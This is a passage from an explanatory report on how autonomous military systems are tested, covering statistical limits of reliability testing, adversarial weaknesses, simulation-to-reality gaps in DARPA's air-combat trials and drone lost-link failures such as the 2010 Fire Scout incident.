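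In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. More common events need far less driving to test. A few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars matched the reported injury rate of human drivers.

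When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. By the end of June 2026 Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo (2026) reported in March that it was driving over four million miles a week, so it would have passed 275 million in early July. Those miles were not free of failures, as Waymo's figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. This is strong evidence that the taxis cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers do.

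But Waymo gathered that evidence by carrying passengers for years. Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody could drive that far before releasing the cars to the public. A military machine has even less opportunity to build such a record, because it may spend years in storage and then face real operating conditions all at once.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated that testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

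Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, repairs had reduced one program's failures from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that the program would reach the required reliability only after 23 repairs, and that the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. They considered it generous to assume that the trend would continue so far beyond the data.

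Testers can also run tests faster than real time. This could work for a system that handles one input a day. If each test took a tenth of a second, the testing would take about 16 months. But a flight-control computer already handles ten inputs a second, so there is little time to save. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

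An average failure rate also does not show how failures cluster. Sparrow and colleagues point out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps simultaneously. Suppose a thousand identical drones each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a mission. If they fail independently, the commander loses about one drone per mission. If they all fail in the same rare kind of fog, the commander loses none on most missions and all of them when that fog appears. Both forces have the same long-run average but pose very different risks.

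### An enemy who looks for the untested case

The 3/n rule applies only if testers draw their trials from the conditions in which people will use the machine. Sparrow and colleagues expect that testers of an autonomous system will seldom know those conditions well enough, even when the system faces no enemy. Nobody can say in advance how often a patrol robot will meet a burning tyre or a child with a kite. When there is an enemy, these frequencies also depend partly on the machine's mistakes, because the enemy can create the conditions that cause them.

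Suppose a supply vehicle stops whenever it sees a certain pattern of netting across a road, and that such netting occurs by chance in one journey in ten million. Testers could complete three million random journeys and would probably never see it. They could then correctly report, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate below one in a million. An enemy who discovers the pattern could make the vehicle fail on every journey by hanging such netting across every road. The software would be unchanged, but the testers' figure applied only while the netting was rare.

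An enemy also has an easier search than the testers, because it needs to find only one serious weakness, not all of them, and may have captured machines to experiment on. Running more random trials reduces this advantage only slowly. Automated search works better because it lets testers look for weaknesses much as an enemy would, but this depends on their imagining the enemy's methods well enough to put them into the simulator.

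Porter and colleagues recommend comparing how quickly an enemy can find a new weakness with how quickly the developers can counter it, rather than treating resistance to enemy tricks as a fixed requirement that a system passes once. If an enemy needs three weeks to find a trick and the developers need eight to fix it, the system is open to a known trick for eight weeks in every eleven. Cutting the repair time to one week reduces that to one week in four. Retesting is part of the repair time, so a test programme that takes months can leave a force exposed.

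### Looking inside the machine

Sparrow and colleagues conclude that testers will have to examine how a system reaches its decisions as well as what it does. Testers who knew that a vehicle was stopping for a shade of red, as in the Pentagon's example, would not trust its perfect record on the test track.

Sparrow and colleagues use radar to show why it helps to know which problems are easy for a system and which are hard. A Doppler radar detects movement, so it should easily pick out a fast vehicle, and if it doesn't, something needs fixing. Slow vehicles are harder because wind-blown objects cause false alarms, and making the radar less sensitive to those objects also makes it miss some real targets. Stationary vehicles may be impossible to detect against some backgrounds, whatever the radar's settings. An engineer who knows this can predict how the radar will perform against thousands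 of untested targets, but there is no comparable theory for autonomous systems.

Without such a theory, testers have to trace each failure to its source. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road at night. Sparrow and colleagues wrote while the investigation was still under way, so they could only set out possible explanations. The software might have mistaken the pedestrian for something harmless, such as a plastic bag. It might have recognised a person but predicted that they would be out of the way in time. Or it might have identified the danger and left the response to the safety driver. These explanations look the same from outside the car, but each calls for a different repair and suggests different situations to test next.

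To tell them apart, engineers have to record what the sensors supplied, how the software interpreted it and which actions it considered. The Department of Defense calls this cognitive instrumentation. According to its guidebook, the method is costly, can produce overwhelming amounts of data and may still not explain a component based on machine learning. Porter and colleagues also report that manufacturers, by claiming trade secrets, have already kept testers from seeing how several otherwise understandable systems work.

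Even a complete record shows only the information the machine used. Sparrow and colleagues describe a vehicle that sets its braking based on the grip of its wheels. Every value in its memory may be correct, yet it may brake badly on ice because it has no information about temperature or the road surface. Testers can notice this gap only if they know that ice affects braking.

### Deciding which tests to run

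The Department of Defense defines test coverage as the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system. It distinguishes this from code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that ran during testing. The depot's testers had run all ten of the drone's rules, so their code coverage could have been 100 per cent, but they had never tested a landing with someone beside the pad.

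Since testers can afford few realistic tests, the guidebook advises them to begin with one component, such as the target-detection software and the camera that feeds it. They run large batches of cheap simulations and set aside the conditions in which the component easily succeeds or is already known to fail. They then run realistic tests in the conditions where the outcome is uncertain. If the results differ from the simulations, the testers correct the simulation model and repeat the batch. Once the results and simulations agree, the testers add more components or conditions and start again.

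The evidence from all these stages goes into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe and effective enough for a particular use. Sparrow and colleagues note that armed forces already accept explosives in this way. Armed forces require the chance of a catastrophic accident to be below one in a million or one in ten million. That is far too low to measure by testing, so engineers use analysis to show that the explosives meet the requirement.

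The weak point of this approach is that testers may set aside conditions in which the machine would fail. Suppose the initial simulations cover a trillion combinations and show the machine succeeding easily in 99.9 per cent of them. Dropping those leaves only a billion for closer study. But if the simulator is wrong about some of the dropped combinations, the realistic tests will not reveal the error, because testers will not run them on those combinations.

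## From simulator to real aircraft in the US air-combat trials

A simulator's errors start to show when software trained in it takes control of a real machine. This has happened in Air Combat Evolution, a programme begun in 2019 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious research for the Pentagon. The programme aimed to develop software that could dogfight, meaning fight another aircraft at close range. DARPA planned to start in simulation, move to small drones and finish with full-size jets.

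### The AlphaDogfight contest

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulated tournament that opened the programme. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, and eight teams wrote agents, programs that fly an aircraft on their own. The most advanced agents used reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and gradually favours those that score well. The laboratory also supplied practice opponents. The simplest flew straight at a fixed speed, and the best had trained by fighting earlier versions of itself.

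In the final, in August 2020, the small company Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then fought a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick and very accurate gunfire as the aircraft first met. In the last fight Banger survived those early passes with aggressive manoeuvres, but still lost. If the two had been evenly matched, the agent would have had only a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights, so it was probably the better fighter under the contest's rules.

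The rules of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials favoured software. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by the team that built Lockheed Martin's agent, describes the simulator. Every agent received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and the opponent's remaining health, all without sensor noise. An opponent took damage whenever it was 500 to 3,000 feet ahead and inside a cone two degrees wide, with no bullets simulated. Damage mounted five times as fast at 500 feet as at 2,500.

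Perfect information matters a great deal with such a narrow cone. At 3,000 feet, the cone's edge is only about 52 feet from the centre line, so an agent that misjudged the opponent's position by 100 feet could aim exactly where it placed the opponent and still do no damage. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event, called the winner's aim "superhuman" but thought the contest was still far from real F-16 combat training.

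### Learned software in a real F-16

The X-62A is a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA used it to skip testing on small drones, which saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Four teams flew AI agents on it in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. The U.S. Air Force's *DOD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights that month. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results.

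The aircraft had made 21 flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In the Air Force article *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, an average of almost 5,000 lines a flight. Engineers often changed the software overnight and flew the new version the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. This is a good way to improve software, but it means the 21 flights did not all test the same system. Even if the software had never changed, 21 random trials without a failure could not have ruled out a failure rate of up to 13 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

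In September 2023 the X-62A, flown by software agents, dogfought a crewed F-16. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights, which is encouraging evidence about safety in those fights. The Air Force's announcement gave no score, so readers can tell little from it about who was winning.

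Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, gives the clearest example of a problem found in flight. Before flying, an agent had to win more than 90 per cent of its attacking matches and lose fewer than 10 per cent of its defensive ones. In early flights, pilots found that the agent still closed in too aggressively when attempting a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers built the limit into the training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. The live flights also required at least 1,000 feet between aircraft. The contest's gun did most damage at half that distance, so an agent that used that range in the air would have broken the safety rules.

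Other parts of the fight remained artificial. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force experimental test pilot, notes that the X-62A flew without real-world sensors, contested conditions or uncooperative enemies. In Have Remy, a 2025 project, agents on the X-62A dodged simulated missiles.

The trials moved to real sensor data in April 2026, in a programme called Have Heat. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* explains that an infrared sensor tracked a T-38 training jet, and the agent used the live data to steer the X-62A towards the jet. Lockheed Martin (2026) counted 27 intercepts over eight flights. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel programme that tested rules to stop an agent from exceeding limits set by its users.

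### Uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force is also buying uncrewed combat jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. One design, Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in October 2025 (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). In April 2026 another, a General Atomics YFQ-42, crashed. The company's president traced the crash to a newly designed autopilot (Aviation Week, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Earlier testing had missed the fault, and the aircraft, unlike the X-62A, had no safety pilot to take over.

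In June the Air Force awarded contracts for production and for autonomy software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). By October a third design had flown, and the Air Force wanted 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*). It had also controlled a YFQ-44A from an F-22 fighter in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*).

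The largest trials came after the production contracts. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test* describes plans to test the aircraft and their software in an exercise called Emerald Flag, and Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the aircraft are taking part in their largest evaluations so far. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that a YFQ-42A has fired a real air-to-air missile at a digital target.

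Each of these trials made some part of the fight real and left another part artificial:

| Trial | Real | Simulated or simplified |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight final, 2020 | A human opponent in the last five fights | Aircraft, sensors and guns |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Aircraft | Opponents and weapons |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Aircraft and opposing F-16 | Sensors and weapons |
| Have Remy, 2025 | Aircraft | Incoming missiles |
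| Have Heat, April 2026 | Aircraft, infrared sensor and target | The enemy, played by a US training jet |
| YFQ-42A missile shot, late 2026 | Aircraft and missile | Target |

### How a simulation can mislead

If a simulator's physics is wrong, the same manoeuvre can have a different result in the real aircraft. For example, suppose a jet is approaching its target 100 metres per second too fast. In the simulator it can lose 10 metres per second every second, so it needs 500 metres to match the target's speed. If the real jet can lose only 8, it needs 625 metres. An agent that learned to start slowing 550 metres from the target would match the target's speed at a safe distance in every simulated run, but would overshoot or hit it in the air. Shield AI does not say whether its agent closed in too fast for this reason.

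Simulated sensors can be too good, as they were in the contest. Designers can add random errors to the readings, but these largely average out. If 25 readings are each off by about 50 feet in random directions, their average is off by only about 10 feet. A misaligned sensor on a real aircraft is off by 50 feet in the same direction every time, so averaging doesn't reduce the error. A simple simulator also delivers every radio message between aircraft immediately and intact, so an agent never has to act on an old message or do without one.

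Timing can differ between the simulator and the aircraft even if the software is identical. Agents in the contest acted every 20 milliseconds. If the computer on a real aircraft takes 30 milliseconds to reach a decision, the agent falls behind. Two jets closing at 1,200 miles per hour cover 176 feet in a tenth of a second, more than three times the radius of the contest's gun cone at its widest. The Department of Defense also warns that some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so running it faster to fit in more tests may make those tests less realistic.

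The designers also create the simulated enemy. One of the laboratory's practice opponents chose from a list of strategies, such as braking sharply when an attacker came up behind so that the attacker would overshoot. An agent can learn to beat every strategy on such a list without becoming good at fighting other opponents. Training against many earlier copies of itself exposes it to more varied opponents, and DeMay and colleagues used this method partly to stop their agent from specialising too narrowly. However, every copy fought under the same rules, and none could bring a second aircraft, jam a radio or hide in cloud, so training gave the agent no practice in responding to these tactics.

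Software trained in a simulator can also come to depend on the simulator's mistakes. Reinforcement learning favours tactics that score well, and a tactic may score well because it is good or because the simulator models it wrongly. Daniel Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed the programme at the time of the contest, joked that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed", according to The Next Web (2020). He raised the possibility that the winning agent had relied on a quirk of the simulator.

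The risk grows with training because the more tactics are tried, the more the simulator is likely to overrate the one that looks best. In a simple example, 1,000 tactics would each work half the time in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, typically about five percentage points. Training picks the tactic that looks best, which will appear to work about 66 per cent of the time. With a million tactics, that figure rises to about 74 per cent, but the chosen tactic still works only half the time in the air.

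### Why more runs do not remove the error

All these faults can make the failure rate in the simulator differ from the real one. Call the simulated rate *q* and the real rate *r*. Testers who run the simulator many times get an estimate of *q*, and its distance from *r* has two parts:

estimate − *r* = (estimate − *q*) + (*q* − *r*)

The first part is sampling error, which comes from the limited number of runs. It is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many runs make it ten times smaller. The second part is the model's own error, which does not depend on the number of runs.

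Suppose a drone fails on 1.1 per cent of real flights. Icing on one sensor causes failures on 1 per cent of flights, but the simulator's builders did not know about it, so the simulator reproduces only the causes of failures on the other 0.1 per cent.

| Simulated runs | Where the estimate will fall 95 per cent of the time | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 to 0.16 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
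| 1 million | 0.094 to 0.106 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| 100 million | 0.0994 to 0.1006 per cent | 1.1 per cent |

The last estimate is a hundred times more precise than the first, but the real rate is still 11 times higher than estimated. Testers who look only at precision will become more confident in a wrong estimate.

By the 3/n rule, a million simulated runs without a failure put the failure rate below three in a million, but only for failures that the simulator can produce. If something the simulator leaves out causes one real flight in 1,000 to crash, the real failure rate is at least one in 1,000, however many simulated runs succeed. That is more than 300 times the limit from a million runs.

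Model error can also make a simulator harder than real flight. If the simulated aircraft has too much drag or the enemy is too capable, the system will fail in ways it never would in the air. Testers may then reject a good system or make it needlessly cautious, which is wasteful but usually less dangerous than overestimating it.

The Have Remy agents trained on billions of simulated missions and then flew just over 100 live test points, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). If those test points had been random trials of one agent and had all matched the simulation, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the mismatch rate at about 3 per cent. The simulated missions cannot lower that bound by themselves, so testers would need more flights or a good reason to believe that the simulator leaves out nothing important.

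### What simulation does well

Simulation is still necessary. Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of data, and *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out that data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified. Shield AI's agents fly millions of simulated dogfights a day. A single pair of jets would need nine and a half years of non-stop flying to complete a million five-minute fights. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, describes live testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible".

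Simulation is also the only sensible place for some tests, such as firing missiles at a crewed X-62A to see whether an agent can dodge them, or flying two jets at each other until they collide. A rare coincidence, such as an engine fault during a missile attack, might take years to occur in flight, but a simulator can produce it a thousand times in a morning.

A failure in a simulator is often more informative than a success because it gives engineers a specific sequence of events to examine, whereas even a million clean runs may reflect what the builders left out of the simulator. Engineers can check whether the fault is in the aircraft's software or the simulator, then fix it. Lockheed Martin's engineers also used their simulator to recreate behaviour seen in flight, and tested a correction there within hours.

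Simulators are perhaps most valuable for finding the uncertain conditions worth testing live. The Department of Defense recommends using simulations to predict how much testers would learn from each possible live test. Testers should still make a few flights where the simulator predicts no trouble, in case it misses a failure.

### Checking a simulator against real flights

An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it critical to fly agents on the X-62A so that engineers can compare live flights with simulated ones. *Modeling and Simulation of Autonomous Vehicular Systems at ERDC* (Song, Gates and Fairley, 2025) describes a step-by-step method that the US Army uses for ground vehicles. Engineers check each component first and then the whole vehicle, because checking only the whole vehicle can miss errors that cancel out. If the simulated brakes are too strong and the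 tyres too slippery, the stopping distance may be right on a dry road but badly wrong on a wet one.

Engineers also need to set aside data from some flights when they adjust a simulator. If they adjust it until it matches 20 flights, its agreement with those 20 proves little, since they would have kept adjusting until it matched. A better test is whether it predicts the flights they set aside.

Even a simulator that passes can be trusted only near the conditions of those flights. Suppose a drone's camera misses 1 per cent of targets at one kilometre, 4 per cent at two and 9 per cent at three. An engineer fits a straight line to these results for use in the simulator, which then matches all three to within one percentage point. At eight kilometres, the line predicts that the camera will miss 29 per cent. If the true miss rate follows the square of the distance, as the first three results do,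 the camera will miss 64 per cent. The validation data would not have revealed the error, because a line and a curve can be very close over a short range.

Song and colleagues argue that once engineers have validated a model in normal conditions, they can extend it to rain, fog and dust. This is reasonable if they have measured how rain affects the sensors, for example by spraying water in front of a camera in a laboratory. Without such measurements, the extension is a guess, like the one about eight kilometres. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, are similarly cautious about methods borrowed from carmakers and other civilian industries. Those methods have a good record there, but researchers still need to validate them in hostile conditions.

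It is also hard to know which conditions count as near, because even a 1 per cent error in the simulator can reverse a close decision between two routes. The flights that validated the simulator reflected how the old agent flew. A retrained agent may use manoeuvres that none of those flights included, and so may rely on parts of the simulator that nobody has checked.

### Varying the simulator

If engineers don't know the exact drag or delay of the real aircraft, they can train an agent on many values instead of one, a method called domain randomisation. In the earlier example, an agent trained with a deceleration of 10 metres per second every second would overshoot in a real jet that managed only 8. If the simulator picks a new value between 7 and 12 for each run, and the agent cannot tell which one applies, it has to start slowing at about 714 metres to be safe every time. That works in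 the real jet, which needs 625. The agent also gains little from exploiting a simulator error that disappears on the next run. The drawback is that the approach is slower than necessary.

The Have Remy project tested the idea in flight. According to Aerospace America, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents in simple, randomised simulations, moved the best ones through more detailed simulators and flew at least five of them. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the team hoped real conditions would fall within the range of the randomised ones. The agents mostly behaved as expected, and participants agreed that the method had worked.

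The evidence is promising but limited. It comes from about six flights, judged by people who had worked on the project, and neither Aerospace America nor Lockheed Martin describes a comparison with an agent trained without randomisation. One agent also surprised its crew by rolling right and pushing the nose over to make a left turn, which left them floating out of their seats. Because the missile was simulated, the flight showed that a real F-16 could perform the manoeuvre, but not that it would evade a real missile.

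Randomisation covers only the settings that somebody thought to vary, and only within the chosen ranges. If the true deceleration is 6, a range of 7 to 12 leaves it out. Randomisation also can't cover an effect that is missing from the simulator, such as ice on a sensor, because there is no setting to vary.

Testers can also compare simulators built by different teams, since one team may notice what another missed. If an agent succeeds in one simulator and fails in another, at least one simulator is wrong, and testers can use the disagreement to help choose what to fly next. The Department of Defense recommends government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer, although it notes that simulation platforms are difficult to connect because they differ even in how they represent rotation.

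Agreement between simulators is hard to interpret because the teams that build them often share textbooks, flight data and intelligence about the enemy. If three teams work independently and each has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking some effect, all three will overlook it only once in 1,000 times. But if all three take their model of an enemy missile from the same report, and the report has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is still one in ten. Something similar may have happened in 2003, when two Patriot batteries with the same radar and software confirmed each other's mistake.

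## Aircraft that lose contact with their operators

The X-62A carried safety pilots who could take over from its software at any moment, but the operator of an uncrewed aircraft can step in only while the radio link works. Designers therefore program lost-link behaviour, which tells the aircraft what to do when the link fails, usually to fly home. This is one of the simplest forms of autonomy, but in August 2010 a US Navy helicopter lost contact with its operator and did not fly home as programmed.

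### The Fire Scout near Washington

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is a small uncrewed helicopter that Northrop Grumman designed to scout for warships. On 2 August 2010, one took off on a routine test flight from Webster Field, a naval airfield in southern Maryland. About 75 minutes into the flight, its operators lost their link to it. The helicopter should have flown back automatically. Instead, it flew about 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington, according to *Fire Scout to resume flying at Yuma* (Cavas, 2010).

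The operators restored the link by moving to another ground control station, then ordered the helicopter home, where it landed undamaged. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman as saying that the operators had been out of contact with the helicopter for about 20 minutes and that it was about 40 miles from Washington. At an estimated average speed of about 70 miles an hour, it could have reached the city in another 35 minutes.

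When the Navy lost control of a drone near Washington, D.C., the people defending the city had to guess what it would do next. Admiral James Winnefeld, who was in charge of US air defence, wondered whether to shoot it down or let it run out of fuel and "hopefully crash in a farmer's field". Fighters were about to take off when the Navy regained control, according to CBS News' *Errant Drone near D.C. almost Shot Down*. Winnefeld also said that the military was "not close" to firing, as Malenic reported in *Northcom Chief Eyes Light-Attack Planes For Homeland Role*.

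The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a command from the ground apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and this caused the software to abandon the routine. Losing a link and receiving a command are both ordinary events, but the fault appeared only when they happened in quick succession.

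The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts and developed a software fix. Cavas reported that the Navy planned to restart flights over the emptier area around Yuma, Arizona, and to return to Maryland only after engineers had validated the new software. Flights resumed that autumn with the updated software and new operating restrictions, according to FlightGlobal.

Testers had tried the basic function in June 2003, when they deliberately shut off the links to an earlier Fire Scout model at the same airfield. It flew back, landed and switched itself off, according to SpaceWar's *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown* (2003). The Navy also pointed out that Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006 without a similar incident.

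Those hours were weak evidence, because the fault could appear only when a link failed. Suppose a command causes trouble only if it arrives in the last half-second before the routine starts, and operators send a command every 50 seconds on average. The fault would then appear in about one lost link in 100. After 50 lost links, there would be a 60 per cent chance that it had not appeared.

A deliberate test may be even less likely to find such a fault. A link that fails by itself may fade and cut in and out first, so a late command can still get through. Switching off the transmitter is the easiest test to arrange, but it prevents any last-moment command and so leaves out the sequence that apparently caused the trouble in 2010.

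In June 2011 DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported on the Fire Scout to Congress. CDR Salamander's *Fire Scout Early Fielding Report* (2011), a post on a naval blog, quotes the report's finding that contractors' test pilots had flown 1,250 of the programme's 1,500 hours in controlled conditions. None of their tests included bad weather or electronic combat. Operators could also lose contact with the aircraft if they deleted a target from a list in their software during a flight, and they then had to follow an emergency procedure to regain it. The Navy had already sent Fire Scouts to Libya and Afghanistan by the time of the report.

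Other aircraft were lost after contact failed. In September 2009, controllers lost contact with an armed MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan, and it headed for the border with Tajikistan. A US F-15E fighter helped bring it down with a missile, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*. In 2017, an MQ-1B Predator disappeared after losing its satellite link about 16 hours into a mission. Investigators could not explain why the link never came back, according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019).

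### States, triggers and timers

Lost-link software has states, such as flying the mission, waiting, returning and landing, and triggers that move the aircraft from one state to another. The software can detect only that messages have stopped arriving, so it restarts a timer with every message and declares the link lost when the timer reaches a limit. A short limit makes the aircraft abandon its mission at every brief gap in messages, while a longer one lets it fly further with nobody in control.

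*RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* gives the sequence for the Shadow, a small US reconnaissance aircraft, on flights in US airspace:

1. After 15 seconds without contact, fly directly to a holding point chosen before launch, at no more than 2,000 feet.
2. Circle there and wait for the link to return.
3. If it has not returned after an hour, stop the engine and open a parachute.

Other designs let the user choose the aircraft's response, as described in *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4. By default, a drone running PX4 first holds its position for a set time so that the user can intervene. It then carries out the action the user selected, such as returning, landing or stopping its motors. If two problems trigger different actions, the drone takes the more severe one. For example, if one failed link triggers a return and another triggers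 a landing, the drone lands.

The action also depends on what still works. If a drone on an autonomous flight can no longer estimate its position, PX4 attempts a return, which requires a valid position and a recorded home. If the drone lacks either, it attempts a controlled landing, and if that is also impossible, it descends. A drone set to "return" may therefore come down several kilometres away.

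Procedures for larger aircraft also vary. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, describes a NASA simulation that used three procedures from current practice. After losing contact, the aircraft turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or continued along its programmed route. At the simulated aircraft's cruising speed of 110 knots, waiting eight minutes instead of one takes the aircraft about 13 nautical miles further out.

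Twelve retired air traffic controllers managed busy traffic near Los Angeles while a simulated drone followed each procedure. The researchers found no significant difference in safety, efficiency or workload between the procedures, or between them and flights on which nothing went wrong. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small effect, but the result suggests that controllers can cope with any of these procedures if the aircraft follows it. The simulated drone always followed the procedure, and its pilot called the controllers when the link failed. Fern and colleagues cite the Fire Scout as a real aircraft that did not do what its crew expected.

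Designers must also decide what happens when contact returns. The chip maker NXP warns in its guide to building drones that reconnecting cancels the action triggered by the loss of the radio link. If a drone has landed itself, its motors could restart while someone is holding it.

An aircraft that abandons its return home and resumes its mission as soon as a message arrives can end up flying back and forth. If it turns for home after 15 seconds of silence and a message gets through every 30 seconds, it flies outwards for 15 seconds and homewards for 15, and stays in roughly the same place until it runs low on fuel. The designer could require a minute of steady contact before the mission resumes, but then an operator who urgently needs control would have to wait. An emergency override would avoid that wait, but it would also allow late commands like the one that apparently confused the Fire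 Scout.

Many drones have two layers of software, each with its own states and timers. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an autopilot that reacts after 60 seconds without a signal and mission software that reacts after 20. The gap lets the mission software try to recover before the autopilot steps in, but it also requires developers to check what happens when either layer changes state while the other is in the middle of an action.

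Chambers and colleagues built a program that searches for such faults by varying the timing of events in a simulator. In one series of tests, the operator switched the drone to a mode for manual control during take-off. The results depended on the delay before the switch:

| Delay before the switch | Runs with a failure |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100 per cent |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65 per cent |
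| 5 to 10 seconds | 0 per cent |

The delay mattered because the autopilot changed modes during take-off. Every switch that arrived before that change failed, and all later ones worked. A tester who always waited six seconds would never have seen a failure. The program found several faults that the drone's developers had missed, and the researchers checked its results on real drones.

*Avis* (2021), which describes another automated testing tool, reports ten previously unknown bugs in PX4 and a second popular autopilot, ArduPilot. The tool made sensors fail at various points in simulated flights. Three of the bugs caused the drone to fly away without responding to its user. One of these appeared when a gyroscope failed just as the drone was switching from its planned route to a return flight.

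### How the cases multiply

Consider a patrol aircraft with a single lost-link rule, which is to fly straight home. The result depends on at least four conditions. The aircraft may be near home, far away, or on the far side of an area it must not enter. It may have ample fuel, barely enough or too little. Its satellite navigation may be working, jammed or spoofed. It may be taking off, travelling, searching or landing. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4, or 108 cases, of which six appear here:

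| Position | Fuel | Satellite navigation | Phase | Result of the rule | Obstacle to a live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Ample | Working | Travelling | Lands safely | None |
| Near | Ample | Working | Taking off | Turns back while low and slow | A mistake could destroy the aircraft |
| Far | Too little | Working | Searching | Comes down on the way | The aircraft has to crash or land away from base |
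| Beyond a forbidden area | Ample | Working | Travelling | Flies through the forbidden area | Testers need a safe stand-in for the area |
| Far | Barely enough | Jammed | Travelling | Drifts off course and may run out of fuel | Jamming can endanger the flight and other aircraft |
| Near | Ample | Spoofed | Landing | Lands in the wrong place | A false position close to the ground is dangerous |

Because of these obstacles, live tests tend to cover the case in the top row, where the rule works best. The link may also fail permanently, return once, or drop and return repeatedly, which triples the total number of cases to 324.

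Conditions can also change after the link fails. From each of the 108 cases, a change in one condition can move the aircraft to any of nine others, which gives 972 possible transitions. Some, such as an increase in fuel, cannot happen in flight. The transitions most likely to go untested occur while the aircraft is responding to the lost link, such as when satellite navigation fails on the way home or contact returns just before touchdown. A test that only cuts the link in steady flight and lets the aircraft land covers none of these.

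In the PX4 autopilot, one failure can disable the protection against another. PX4 can compare the remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, and turn the drone back while it still has enough battery to return. But without a valid position estimate, this safeguard never triggers and gives no warning. Jamming that deprives a drone of its position could therefore also remove its protection against flying too far on a low battery. A simpler safeguard would still react when the battery falls to a fixed level, but it doesn't account for the distance home.

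### Carrying on without contact

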